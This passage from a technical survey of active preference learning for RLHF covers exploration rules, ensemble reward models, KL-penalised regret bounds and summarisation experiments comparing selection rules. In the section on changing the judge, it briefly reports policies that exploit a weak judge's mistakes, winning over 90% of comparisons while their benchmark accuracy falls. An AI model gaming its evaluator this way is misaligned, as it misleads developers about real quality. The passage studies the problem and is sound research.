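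The full bound contains another factor that shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons collected beforehand. If the rater's chance of error is at most 20%, a thousand earlier comparisons make this factor about e^(−128). The factor doesn't depend on S or A, so it implies that a thousand comparisons are nearly enough to solve a problem of any size, which is hard to believe. The main term does grow with S, which is a weakness for language models because their "situation" is the entire text so far, making S enormous. The practical evidence is more modest. An approximate version of the algorithm outperformed earlier methods in two small simulated environments and produced images with higher final reward than Dueling Posterior Sampling did.

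### Getting every pair right

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, set a more demanding goal. Their learner has a fixed pool of prompts with two responses each. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must predict the preferred response correctly for every pair, using as few labels as possible. They object to judging a reward model only by its top choice. A model that ranks A first but confuses B with C has no shortfall, although it would mislead anyone choosing between B and C.

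Most earlier methods ask for labels where the estimated difference in reward is most uncertain. Zhao and Jun point out that a very uncertain difference may already be clearly positive, in which case another label is wasted. A more precise estimate that could still fall on either side of zero needs more data. Their reasoning makes the required number of labels roughly proportional to

log(1/δ) · max (u/g)²,

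where the maximum is over all pairs, g is the true difference in reward, and u measures how poorly the chosen mix of labels pins that difference down. They also prove a lower bound, and the main term of their guarantee comes within a factor of it that depends on the largest reward difference.

The hardest pair determines how many labels are needed, and halving its reward difference can quadruple that number. An exact tie would make the task impossible, so the theory assumes there are none. The task applies the same strict right-or-wrong criterion to the whole pool, so it has the same weakness with near-ties. The criterion may still suit a reward model that has to rank many kinds of responses.

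The method that Mehta and colleagues proposed in 2023 belongs with best-policy identification, because responses shown during learning do not count towards the shortfall that it bounds. According to Zhao and Jun, its guarantee concerns the learned policy's largest shortfall on any prompt, the same standard that Das and colleagues use. Liu, Chen and colleagues class the method as regret minimisation, perhaps because it treats the problem as a contextual dueling bandit.

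### Whether exploration has to be deliberate

All these methods explore on purpose. Ordinary sampling also explores to some extent, because a language model gives varied answers to the same prompt. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is not enough in hard domains, where good responses rarely turn up by chance. Their method adds a bonus for kinds of comparison that the existing data cover poorly.

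The theoretical dispute involves a penalty that developers usually include in training. They want high rewards, but they don't want the policy to drift far from a reference policy, normally the model as it was before this stage. So they maximise

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies give every response the same probability, and it grows as they move apart. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. The best policy under this penalty gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β), so every response the reference policy can produce keeps a nonzero probability. Regret here usually means the shortfall in the penalised objective.

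Li and Yan (2025) prove in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that some deliberate exploration fails badly. They study optimistic rules, which favour responses that might be very good given the data so far. One such rule draws both responses from the current policy. In one example, there are three equally likely responses at the start, one with a reward of 1 and two with a reward of 0. With probability 4/9, the first comparison is between bad responses, so the learner still knows nothing about how the good response compares with them. The rule measures its optimism against a fixed policy, which in the clearest case always gives the good response. Optimism then means assuming that the bad responses are far better than the good one. As a result, the next policy almost never produces the good response, and further comparisons between bad responses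 cannot correct the error.

With probability at least 16%, the shortfall stays above one half for e^(r_max/β)/2 rounds, where r_max is the largest reward the learner considers possible, and regret grows linearly throughout. Li and Yan cite about 0.01 and 0.02 as the best values of β for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences. With β = 0.02 and r_max = 1, this period lasts more than 10²¹ rounds.

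Drawing the second response from the reference policy avoids this problem but can create another. Suppose the reference policy nearly always gives a response with a reward of 0, and only rarely gives one of two good responses, with rewards of 10 and 8. The learner then almost always compares a good response with the bad one, and the good response wins. It finds out that both are good but not which is better. Li and Yan prove that this can also last a long time, up to about the number of rounds the reference policy needs to produce a given good response.

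To fix this, they compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and measure optimism against the current policy. The previous policy improves along with the current one, so comparisons stay informative. Regret then grows at most as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), multiplied by a polynomial in the number of responses, r_max and log T. The exponent is close to one half for small β and two thirds for β = 1. They prove this only for a fixed set of responses with no prompts.

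Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion: under a KL penalty, the learner needs no exploration bonus at all. Their greedy learner fits a reward function to the data and adopts the policy that would be best if the fit were exact. It draws one response from this policy and the other from the reference policy. Its regret is at most of order

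e^(1/β) · D · log(N·T/δ),

where N is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one, and D measures how complex that set is. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1.

Two facts explain the logarithm. First, the penalty prevents the best policy from making any response more than e^(1/β) times as probable as it is under the reference policy, so the reference policy also shows the best policy's likely responses reasonably often. Second, the penalty makes the policy change smoothly with the estimated rewards. A tiny error can switch an unpenalised policy from one response to another, but under the penalty a small error shifts the probabilities only slightly, and the loss is proportional to the square of the error. Squared errors shrink roughly as 1/t after t rounds, so their sum over T rounds grows as log T.

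The two results are compatible because the same exponential appears in both. The trap in the first of Li and Yan's examples lasts for about e^(r_max/β) rounds, and the greedy bound is proportional to e^(1/β), with r_max equal to 1. This factor is 2.7 for β = 1 but about 5 × 10²¹ for β = 0.02, where the greedy bound gives no useful guarantee within any realistic number of rounds.

The range of rewards also matters. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best response beats the worst at most 73% of the time, so the outcome of every comparison is uncertain. The example with rewards of 10, 8 and 0 breaks this assumption. A greedy learner would probably get stuck in that example too, because it draws pairs the same way as the rules that fail. It would escape from the other example, where the reference policy supplies the good response a third of the time.

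Deliberate exploration is therefore unnecessary when the penalty is strong relative to the range of rewards, but the theory gives little reason to think so when the penalty is weak. Wu and colleagues ran their simulations with β = 1 and six possible responses, which is close to the most favourable case. Greedy sampling did nearly as well as optimism, with slightly higher regret as the rounds went on.

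Another way to remove the exponential factor is to measure regret in win rates. According to Zhang and colleagues, recent methods use "preference regret", which measures how much more often the best policy's response would beat the sampled opponent. Against an opponent with a reward of 0, a response with a reward of 10 wins 99.995% of the time and one with a reward of 8 wins 99.966%. The difference in reward is 2, but the preference regret is only 0.0003. The bound improves largely because such mistakes now add little to the regret.

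### The conflict under a KL penalty

A strong penalty nearly removes the conflict between the two goals, because the best policy keeps showing inferior responses and so keeps producing data about them. If the reference policy gives A, B and C equal probability, the best penalised policy is:

| β | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 42% | 7% | 0.22 |
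| 0.1 | 88% | 12% | 2 in a billion | 0.02 |
| 0.02 | over 99.99% | 1 in 22,000 | practically zero | 0.00001 |

With β = 1, even a learner that has found the best policy shows C in 7% of its responses. With β = 0.02, it shows A almost every time, as it would without a penalty, so low regret again leaves it with little data on the alternatives.

The strong penalty also changes what counts as a loss. The penalised objective allows for C, but this does not make a user who gets C any better off. The average reward lost in the first row is more than twice the average of 0.1 that a user would lose by always seeing A and B together.

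The logarithmic bound also counts only the learned policy's shortfall, although Wu and colleagues take the second response in every pair from the reference policy. In the example, that response falls short of A by 0.73 on average. If regret averages the shortfalls of both responses and ignores the penalty, the reference policy adds 0.37 to it in every round, however much the learned policy improves. This makes no difference to paid annotators, but live users would keep getting answers from the older reference policy.

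## How an ensemble of reward models chooses the pair

Practical selection rules use an ensemble of reward models in place of the posterior, the probability distribution over reward functions given the data. The models make similar predictions about two responses when people's choices have settled which is better. Otherwise their predictions differ, and a rule can use those differences to decide which pair to show.

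Disagreement between members measures epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove, rather than the randomness in a person's choice. Suppose every member gives response A a 50% chance of beating response B. The next vote is unpredictable, but the ensemble would learn almost nothing from it. If half the members instead give A a 5% chance and the other half give it 95%, the average is still 50%, but a vote would indicate which half is closer to the truth.

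### Small heads on a shared network

Training twenty full reward models would take about twenty times as much computation as training one, so in most systems the ensemble members share a pretrained transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. The transformer converts the prompt and response into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text. Each member has its own head, a much smaller network that turns the embedding into a reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues put 20 heads, each with two hidden layers of 128 units, on a transformer with 0.4 billion weights. They freeze the transformer, so training changes only the heads, and the transformer has to process each response only once.

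*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 heads of the same size on a reward model with 4 billion weights. The ensemble in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) has 100 members on a model with 9 billion weights and adds less than 5% to the model's size. That model's transformer keeps learning only through a separate main head, not through the ensemble members.

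*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) uses a more general name for such a model, an epistemic neural network. Its reward r(x, y | z) depends on an extra input z, and a random z gives a random reward function. In an ensemble, z is the index of a member.

Because the heads share a transformer, they can all miss the same distinctions. If it gives two responses nearly the same embedding, every head gives them nearly the same reward, even if a reader would see an important difference. The ensemble then looks more certain than it should. Asghari and colleagues list modelling uncertainty deeper in the network as future work. The choice of shared network also seems to matter a great deal. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares several ways to measure the uncertainty of reward models, found that the size and initial training of the underlying model had the largest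 effects. It suggests that most earlier projects would have done better to start from a model already tuned to predict rewards.

### Keeping the members different

Heads with different random starting weights disagree at first, but training on the same data can make them converge. A common remedy is to minimise

Σₖ [ L(φₖ) + λ‖φₖ − φₖ⁰‖² ],

where L measures how badly member k predicts people's choices, φₖ stands for its current weights and φₖ⁰ for its random starting weights. The constant λ sets the strength of the second term, the regulariser. Ordinary regularisation pulls all weights towards zero, which would bring the members closer together. This version pulls each member back towards its own starting point. For responses unlike anything in the data, each member roughly keeps its initial reward. Dwaracherla and colleagues interpret those initial reward functions as draws from a prior,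 the learner's beliefs before it has any data.

Liu, Chen and colleagues print this regulariser with a minus sign. This is almost certainly a misprint, because they write that it pulls the members towards their initial weights, whereas minimising the formula as printed would reward members for moving as far from those weights as possible. Dwaracherla and colleagues, whom they cite for the method, use a plus sign, as do *RewardUQ* and Melikidze and colleagues.

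Even with the right sign, the members can agree too soon. Suppose that a reward model had a single weight and learned it from n noisy measurements. Suppose also that the members' starting weights vary as much as the noise in one measurement, and that the pull towards them counts as one extra measurement. Each member then ends up at

(n · average measurement + starting weight) / (n + 1),

so the spread between members shrinks to 1/(n + 1) of its original size. The spread of the true posterior shrinks only to 1/√(n + 1). After 99 measurements, the members retain 1% of their initial spread, when they should retain 10%.

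An ensemble whose members all train on the same data does not capture the uncertainty that comes from chance variation in that data. Training each member on its own random resample, or adding separate noise to each member's copy, restores this uncertainty. According to *RewardUQ*, some published ensembles use resampling, while the simplest rely only on different random seeds.

Melikidze and colleagues weaken the pull as they collect more data, because they consider it most important early on, when the weights change quickly. In one of their settings for double Thompson sampling, the pull shrinks by 1% each iteration. Less than a ten-thousandth of it is left after the about 950 iterations needed to get through their main set of prompts.

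They also add a small penalty on (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², where y⁺ is the response that won and y⁻ the one that lost. Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so all of one head's rewards could drift well above another's without changing any prediction. The penalty keeps rewards centred near zero, so that this drift is not mistaken for uncertainty.

Asghari and colleagues use fixed prior networks to keep the members of their ensemble different from one another. Each member adds the outputs of two networks, one that is trained and one whose random weights never change. Where there are data, the trained network learns to compensate for the fixed one. Elsewhere it isn't trained to compensate, so the fixed network's random output remains and the members disagree. Random starting weights alone may not preserve these differences, because training can change them.

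### When an ensemble approximates Thompson sampling

Picking a random member in place of a true Thompson draw is called ensemble sampling. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) described an early application to language models in *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models*. Their ensemble consisted of small language models with weights scattered around those of a pretrained one. For each prompt, a randomly chosen member wrote both responses. In a toy language with two tokens, the ensemble learned the intended distribution of responses considerably faster than a single model.

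Picking a member is a coarse substitute for a true draw. Twenty members can represent probabilities only in steps of 5%. If a response has a 5% chance of being the best, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 independent draws ranks it first. Exact Thompson sampling makes a new draw every time, so it would show this response sooner or later. An ensemble reuses its members and can keep passing the response over until further training changes their rankings. *Ensemble Sampling* (2017) warns that this dependence between rounds may hurt performance. For bandits with linear rewards, it gives a bound of the form

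regret of ensemble sampling ≤ regret of Thompson sampling + ε · Δ · T.

Here T is the number of rounds, Δ reflects the gap in reward between options, and ε is an approximation error that a larger ensemble reduces. If ε stays constant, the last term grows in proportion to T.

That is only an upper limit on regret, but an ensemble could do this badly. If all members come to rank the same mediocre response first, and the feedback from showing it never changes that ranking, every draw gives the same answer and the learner stops exploring. A correct posterior would still leave other responses some chance. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (2019) shows that mixing in some uniformly random choices can prevent this. With that addition, about log T members are enough for regret to grow more slowly than T.

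*An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling* (2022), presented as the first rigorous analysis of the method, proves a regret bound that approaches the one for Thompson sampling as the ensemble grows. For a linear bandit with d weights run over T rounds, *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (2023) proves that roughly d log T members are enough for regret of order d^(5/2)·√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (2026) reduces the regret bound to d^(3/2)·√T with about the same number of members, matching the known bound for Thompson sampling.

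Practical ensembles are much smaller than these theorems require. Liu, Chen and colleagues use 20 members. Even if the learner had to estimate only the 128 weights in a head's last layer, d log T would be about 1,400 for 50,000 rounds, before any constants.

The theorems also assume linear rewards that the learner observes directly, one option at a time. In that setting, as *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* points out, the learner can run Thompson sampling exactly, so an ensemble has no clear advantage. The theorems don't cover neural networks trained on comparisons, so the evidence for using ensembles there comes from experiments.

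### Searching among sampled candidates

All the selection rules require the learner to find a response that maximises some quantity, such as the reward under one ensemble member, but there are too many possible responses to search them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens. The learner instead samples a short list of candidates from one or more language models, scores them all and picks from the list. Liu, Chen and colleagues sample 20 candidates per prompt from the current policy, and Asghari and colleagues sample 16. Dwaracherla and colleagues sample 100 from a fixed model. Melikidze and colleagues take one response from each of 30 language models, so their candidates vary much more in quality.

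Sampling also limits the candidates to text that a language model would plausibly write. A search through every possible string would probably turn up text, including gibberish, that a head scores highly by mistake. Dwaracherla and colleagues treat the length of the list as a way to control this risk, since a longer list allows higher rewards but lets the chosen responses move further from the model's usual behaviour.

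The drawback is that no rule can pick a response that isn't on the list. If each sample has a 1% chance of being excellent, a list of 20 has an 18% chance of containing an excellent response, and a list of 100 has a 63% chance.

Training the policy can also narrow the list. Liu, Chen and colleagues worry that a policy trained only on people's choices will average out the differences between ensemble members and so rarely produce a response that only one member rates highly. They therefore train it partly on synthetic comparisons, in which a randomly chosen member picks the winner. After the first 1,000 samples, these make up about 30% of the policy's training data.

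### Double Thompson sampling and BAI-TS

In the formulas below, rₖ(y) is the reward that member k gives to candidate y for the current prompt, and

pₖ(y, y′) = σ(rₖ(y) − rₖ(y′))

is the chance, according to member k, that y beats y′. The term "argmax" means the candidate that makes an expression largest, and "argmin" the one that makes it smallest.

Double Thompson sampling chooses each response with its own draw:

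1. Pick a member k at random and take its favourite candidate, y₁ = argmax rₖ(y).
2. Pick a member l at random and take its favourite, y₂ = argmax rₗ(y).
3. If the two responses are the same, repeat step 2. After a set number of failures, choose y₂ at random from the other candidates.

The limit in step 3 comes from Dwaracherla and colleagues. The published pseudocode of Liu, Chen and colleagues has no limit, so it would loop forever if all members scored the same candidate highest. With the limit, the algorithm instead pairs that candidate with a random one, which may be poor.

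Both responses from ordinary draws are some member's favourite, which makes the rule suitable for live users. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that it suits paid annotation less well because, like plain Thompson sampling, it can neglect responses that might turn out to be the best. Their alternative, BAI-TS, keeps the first step and changes the second:

1. Pick a member k at random and take y₁ = argmax rₖ(y).
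2. Take the candidate whose contest with y₁ the members disagree about most, y₂ = argmax Varₖ[pₖ(y₁, y)].

Varₖ is the variance across members. It is zero when they all predict the same chance of winning, and large when some predict a clear win and others a clear loss.

BAI-TS resembles top-two Thompson sampling, which also pairs a leader with a challenger but requires the challenger to rank first in some draw. In BAI-TS the challenger only has to be hard to judge against the leader, so it can be a response that no member ranks first. The sigmoid limits how poor the challenger is likely to be. If all members predict that a response will lose badly, their predicted chances of it winning are all close to zero and the variance is small, even if they disagree about how bad it is. Liu, Chen and colleagues support the rule with this kind of reasoning and experiments, not with a theorem.

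### Infomax

Infomax drops the requirement that either response should be good. It considers every pair of candidates and chooses the one whose outcome the members disagree about most:

1. For every pair of candidates, compute pₖ(y, y′) for each member.
2. Take (y₁, y₂) = argmax Varₖ[pₖ(y, y′)].

With 16 candidates there are 120 pairs to check, and with 100 there are 4,950. Checking them takes little computation because the rewards are already available. In their pseudocode for this rule, Dwaracherla and colleagues divide one raw reward by the sum of the two, which for rewards of 2 and −1 would give a "probability" of 2. They presumably meant to use the exponentials of the rewards, as the Bradley-Terry model requires.

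In an example from Asghari and colleagues, the prompt asks whether a remark about getting water from foods such as lettuce and melons is positive or negative. Infomax chose to compare "positive" and "Neutral". The pair with the smallest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a choice between those would give little information about which answer is right. The ensemble had not yet learned from any choices, so its random heads scored the answers differently only because the transformer's embeddings of those answers already differed.

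Some versions of the rule measure uncertainty differently. Liu, Chen and colleagues use the variance of the difference in reward, without the sigmoid. Melikidze and colleagues first compute a range of plausible rewards for each response, then choose the pair with the widest range of possible win probabilities. Their version ignores how the rewards vary together across members. Suppose three members give rewards of 1, 0 and −1 to one response and the same rewards to another. Every member predicts a tie, so the variance of the win probability is zero. But the method's range for each reward is −1 to 1, so its range for the win probability is 12% to 88%. The penalty that keeps rewards centred near zero should reduce this problem.

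### Double reversed Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB

Melikidze and colleagues propose two rules for selecting pairs of responses with a large gap in quality. They start from the "delta learning hypothesis" that, for training a policy, the difference between the chosen and rejected responses matters more than how good either one is. Rules based on this idea are meant to produce useful training examples, which are not necessarily the comparisons that reveal most about the reward.

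Double reversed Thompson sampling pairs the best response under one draw with the worst under another:

1. Draw a reward function r at random and take y₁ = argmax r(y).
2. Draw another, r′, and take y₂ = argmin r′(y).
3. If the two responses are the same, repeat step 2, with a random choice after too many failures.

DeltaUCB involves no random draws. For each candidate, it computes the mean reward m(y) and the standard deviation s(y) across members, and then the bounds

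U(y) = m(y) + β·s(y) and L(y) = m(y) − β·s(y).

It selects the pair with the highest optimistic chance of a win for the first response,

(y₁, y₂) = argmax σ(U(y₁) − L(y₂)).

The sigmoid rises with the difference, so the rule takes the candidate with the highest upper bound and the one with the lowest lower bound, if they are different. The constant β, which is unrelated to the β of the KL penalty, controls how much uncertainty counts. If β is large, the rule can choose a response because its reward is uncertain, even when its average reward is mediocre.

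Melikidze and colleagues use the same bounds for Thompson sampling. They draw each response's reward independently and uniformly between L(y) and U(y) instead of picking one ensemble member, so a draw can produce a combination of rewards that no member predicts.

### Four responses and three reward models

A small constructed example shows how far apart the rules can be. For a new prompt, an ensemble of three members gives four candidates these rewards:

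| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| B | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.77 | 0.21 |
| C | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.26 |
| D | −1.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −0.50 | 1.32 |

All members predict high rewards for A and B. Their predictions for C and D differ and are lower on average. The next table gives each member's prediction for every pair, the variance of those predictions, and the regret if the mean rewards are correct.

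| Pair | Chance that the first wins, by member | Variance | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 57%, 45%, 57% | 0.005 | 0.07 |
| A and C | 62%, 94%, 80% | 0.026 | 0.78 |
| B and C | 55%, 95%, 75% | 0.041 | 0.85 |
| A and D | 97%, 69%, 95% | 0.024 | 1.20 |
| B and D | 96%, 73%, 93% | 0.016 | 1.27 |
| C and D | 95%, 12%, 82% | 0.200 | 1.98 |

Double Thompson sampling always shows A and B, unless it runs out of attempts and chooses at random. Members 1 and 3 score A highest and member 2 scores B highest, so no draw can produce C or D.

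BAI-TS starts with A two thirds of the time and with B otherwise. In both cases it adds C, because the predicted preference between C and the first response has the largest variance across the ensemble. When the first response is A, the variance is 0.026 for C and 0.024 for D. Without the sigmoid, the rule would choose D, because A's lead over D varies more across the members than its lead over C. But all the members score A fairly well above D, so the exact size of that lead has less effect on A's predicted probability of winning.

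Infomax shows C and D, whose variance of 0.200 is nearly five times that of any other pair. The versions based on reward differences and on ranges also select this pair. C and D also have the highest regret in the table, about 30 times that of A and B.

Reversed Thompson sampling shows A and D more often than any other pair. It shows them 44% of the time if each draw picks an ensemble member, and about 63% of the time if draws are uniform between the bounds with β = 1.

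With β = 1, DeltaUCB also shows A and D. The upper bound for A is 2.0 and the lower bound for D is −1.8, which gives the largest optimistic gap. With β = 2, the upper bound for C rises to 2.85, above those of A and B, and DeltaUCB picks C and D, as infomax does. Melikidze and colleagues tried both values and preferred β = 2 for collecting DPO data and β = 1 for training reward models. A rule meant to pick a good response and a bad one can therefore pick two whose rewards are uncertain if it gives uncertainty too much weight.

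Dwaracherla and colleagues object that infomax can use votes to refine the reward estimate of a response that earlier feedback has already ruled out, for example by comparing C with D when A and B are both better. Whether those votes are wasted depends on what the responses have in common.

Suppose the three members are the only possible reward functions and are equally likely at the start. Only member 2 prefers B to A. A vote between A and B moves the probability that member 2 is right from 33% to 28% if A wins, or to 39% if B wins. A vote between C and D moves it from 33% to 6% if C wins, or to 79% if D wins. Comparing C and D, the two poor responses, therefore gives much more information about whether A or B is better than comparing A and B directly.

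Having only three possible reward functions makes the connection between the two questions unrealistically strong. Many more reward functions would fit a real dataset, and some would agree about C and D but disagree about A and B. To choose between those functions, the learner would have to compare A with B or another pair on which their predictions differ.

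## A direct comparison of online and offline performance

Liu, Chen and colleagues compared the online and offline performance of double Thompson sampling, BAI-TS and infomax under the same conditions. Double Thompson sampling did best online and worst offline. This fits the theory that low regret slows learning, but the experiment was small, and the theory is only one of several possible explanations.

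### The experiment

The task was to summarise Reddit posts from a public dataset called TL;DR. The policies were open language models from the Pythia family, with 1, 2.8 or 6.9 billion weights. Each had already been trained to imitate the summaries in the dataset. The experimenters set aside 50,000 posts as training prompts and allowed 50,000 comparisons.

The experiment used a reward model with 8 billion weights, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, in place of human judges, and the response it scored higher always counted as the preferred one. The 20-member ensemble used a much smaller transformer, with 0.4 billion weights. Liu, Chen and colleagues chose this difference in size because human preferences can be more complex than anything the learner can model.

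Learning went in small steps:

1. The policy wrote 20 candidate responses to each prompt in a batch of 128.
2. The selection rule picked a response pair for each prompt.
3. The judge chose the winners, except in the share of pairs that ensemble members labelled.
4. The ensemble trained on the judge's labels so far, and the policy trained on the new batch, including the ensemble's labels.

The next batch of candidates came from the updated policy. Earlier exploration experiments had usually updated the policy only a few times or not at all, so they could not show how a selection rule and a changing policy affect each other.

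Liu, Chen and colleagues tested all three model sizes in their main experiments, but to save computation they compared the selection rules only on the 1B model. They ran each rule three times with different random seeds. In the offline tests, the policy always took the most probable next token instead of sampling. They used the same judge for the online and offline win rates.

### Opposite rankings

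| Rule | Online performance | Offline performance |
|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson sampling | Best | Worst |
| BAI-TS | Middle | Best |
| Infomax | Worst | Middle |

Liu, Chen and colleagues present the results as curves and discuss the order of the rules but not the size of the gaps between them. With three runs per rule, a small gap could be due to chance. Their offline claim is also mainly that BAI-TS and infomax improved the policy with fewer comparisons than double Thompson sampling. The three policies might not still differ after many more comparisons.

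The online order is unsurprising, because online performance depends on which candidates the rule picks as well as on how good the policy is. Suppose the rewards of the 20 candidates follow a bell curve and the ensemble ranks them perfectly. The best two are on average 1.64 standard deviations better than a typical response from the policy, while a pair with the best candidate and an average one is only 0.93 better. A policy trained with BAI-TS would have to improve by about 0.7 standard deviations more to catch up. Real ensembles rank less accurately, which shrinks this gap, but double Thompson sampling still has a large initial advantage.

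The offline ranking is more informative because every policy answers the test prompts without a selection rule. The comparison covered only these three rules, so it doesn't show how good the online responses would have been if the policy had shown two random samples, as most developers do.

### Two explanations for the offline order

Liu, Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons why double Thompson sampling came last offline. One is that it collects less informative comparisons, because it chooses responses the ensemble expects to be good rather than those whose comparison would reduce the ensemble's uncertainty. The other is that the two responses it chooses are similar in quality, which they say shrinks the gradients used to update the policy's weights.

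Infomax came second, although it looks for the pair with the most disagreement and so should have come first if only information mattered. Information could still explain the results if it has to be about good responses, since infomax may use comparisons to distinguish poor ones. But infomax measured disagreement in rewards and BAI-TS measured it in chances of winning, so some of the gap between them may come from that difference.

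The deterministic judge makes the first explanation harder to assess. Suppose the ensemble is evenly split over which of two responses is better, so that settling the question takes one bit of information. If the responses' true rewards differ by only 0.2, one vote from a person who follows the Bradley-Terry model gives about 0.007 bits. If the rewards differ by 3, it gives 0.72 bits, about a hundred times as much. A deterministic judge gives the full bit in both cases because it never picks the response with the lower score.

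Double Thompson sampling tends to produce close comparisons, on which the judge's choices in this experiment were much less noisy than real people's would be. The ensemble did not benefit fully from this, because it learned as if the judge's choices were noisy. Even so, double Thompson sampling might fall further behind offline with human annotators than it did here.

The explanation based on gradients also depends on the paired responses having similar wording. DPO's changes to their probabilities largely cancel when the texts are nearly the same, but double Thompson sampling picks responses with similar rewards, which may be worded differently. Two good summaries of one post may well share many words, but the comparison measured only win rates, so it doesn't show whether the paired texts were nearly the same often enough to slow training.

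The design cannot separate the two explanations because each comparison trains both the ensemble and the policy. A more informative pair improves the ensemble, which then chooses better pairs and supplies better labels for about 30% of the policy's training data. The same pair may also give the policy a larger gradient. Either effect would raise offline performance.

One way to separate the explanations would be to keep the policy fixed and use the ensemble only to choose the best of several responses at test time. Any difference between the selection rules would then come from what the ensemble had learned. Liu, Chen and colleagues built such a system for another part of their study but did not use it to compare the rules. To test the second explanation, they could have trained new policies on equally informative pairs that varied in how similar the two responses were.

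Double Thompson sampling supplied the best responses but produced the slowest improvement, which is evidence against the idea that the policy mainly needs good responses to imitate.

### Gains over passive collection

Most of the study concerns the setting with paid annotators and compares a complete system, called SEA ("sample-efficient alignment"), with passive collection. In passive collection, the policy still learns continually, but each pair is two ordinary samples from it. SEA reached the same offline win rate with between a fifth and a half as many comparisons.

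SEA also beat passive collection at all three model sizes and with three related methods of training on pairs (DPO, IPO and SLiC). The gain was much larger with DPO than with the other two. Passive collection beat training on a fixed dataset. With each of the three methods, training on the fixed dataset gave the 1B model a win rate of about 70% against its initial version.

Two earlier exploration methods did less well. Active preference learning (APL) picks pairs for which the policy's probabilities imply a large difference in reward. It learned considerably faster than passive collection with the 1B model but hardly differed from it with the 6.9B model. XPO adds an optimism bonus to the DPO training objective. It slightly improved the final 1B policy but did worse than passive collection with the larger models.

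The saving of 2 to 5 times belongs to the whole system, which differs from passive collection in more than its selection rule. To find out which parts helped, Liu, Chen and colleagues compared seven variants on the 1B model, all using DPO where they trained a policy:

| Variant | Choice of pairs | What learns | Response at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passive | Policy | Policy's own |
| 2 | Active | Policy and ensemble | Policy's own |
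| 3 | Active | Both, with some labels from the ensemble | Policy's own |
| 4 | Passive | Policy and ensemble | Ensemble's favourite of several |
| 5 | Active | Policy and ensemble | Ensemble's favourite of several |
| 6 | Active | Both, with some labels from the ensemble | Ensemble's favourite of several |
| 7 | Active | Ensemble only | Ensemble's favourite of several from the initial policy |

Active selection helped in both comparisons that isolate it, variant 2 against variant 1 and variant 5 against variant 4. Training the policy partly on the ensemble's labels improved performance further in variants 3 and 6. Variant 7 stopped improving once its ensemble had settled, because its fixed policy limited how good the candidates could be. This variant resembles the system of Dwaracherla and colleagues, who also kept their policy fixed.

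These comparisons do not show that the gain came from exploring uncertain responses. The active variants used a reward model to choose from 20 candidates, while the passive ones took two samples without assessing their quality. Part of the benefit may come from finding a better response to train on. A variant that picked pairs by their average reward across the ensemble, ignoring disagreement, would have tested this.

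### Changing the judge

Liu, Chen and colleagues also tested the methods with GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, as the judge, asking it to choose between responses. They wanted a judge with some of the randomness of human choices, and the results varied more between runs. SEA again learned fastest and reached the highest win rate.

The order of the other methods changed. APL learned quickly at first, but passive collection overtook it. XPO became better than passive collection after an unstable start. If the ranking of exploration methods depends this much on the judge, the ranking of the three selection rules might too, but Liu, Chen and colleagues compared those rules only with the deterministic judge.

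Using one judge for both training and testing is another weakness. A policy can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which raises its win rate even if people would not like its responses better. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with a weak judge, some policies won over 90% of comparisons with their initial versions while their accuracy on seven standard tests fell by more than 10%. A more capable reward model from the Skywork series did much less damage. This is somewhat reassuring about the judge in the summarisation experiment, but that judge's win rates still cannot replace readers' opinions.

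Oh and colleagues compared APL with choosing pairs at random from the policy's samples. They used four newer models with up to 7 billion weights, on tasks involving helpfulness, harmlessness and general instructions. APL did not consistently improve win rate, and it took about 20 times as long per update.

APL did help in one unstable case. With random selection, training the small model Gemma-2B to be harmless sometimes ruined its general abilities, and APL prevented this. Both experiments suggest that APL adds little with larger or newer models. But APL uses neither an ensemble nor Thompson sampling, so its failure is weak evidence about BAI-TS.

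### Separate tests for training and deployment

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction between paid annotation and live use in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, calling the two stages training and deployment. Each stage has its own goal and selection rule. In training, they count only the final policy's shortfall, so their rule chooses the prompt and pair of responses whose difference in reward is least certain. In deployment, they count the regret of both responses.

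Their deployment rule keeps every candidate response that could still be the best, given the uncertainty about its reward, and then picks the most uncertain pair among those. This should exclude responses that the data have already ruled out, but a response can remain just because little is known about it.

The rule's safety for users depends on its allowance for uncertainty. In the earlier ensemble of three members, responses A and B looked good, while C and D looked uncertain and worse on average. If the allowance is one standard deviation of the difference in reward, only A and B remain candidates, and the rule shows them. If it is two standard deviations, C also remains a candidate, and the rule shows B and C, with about 12 times the regret.

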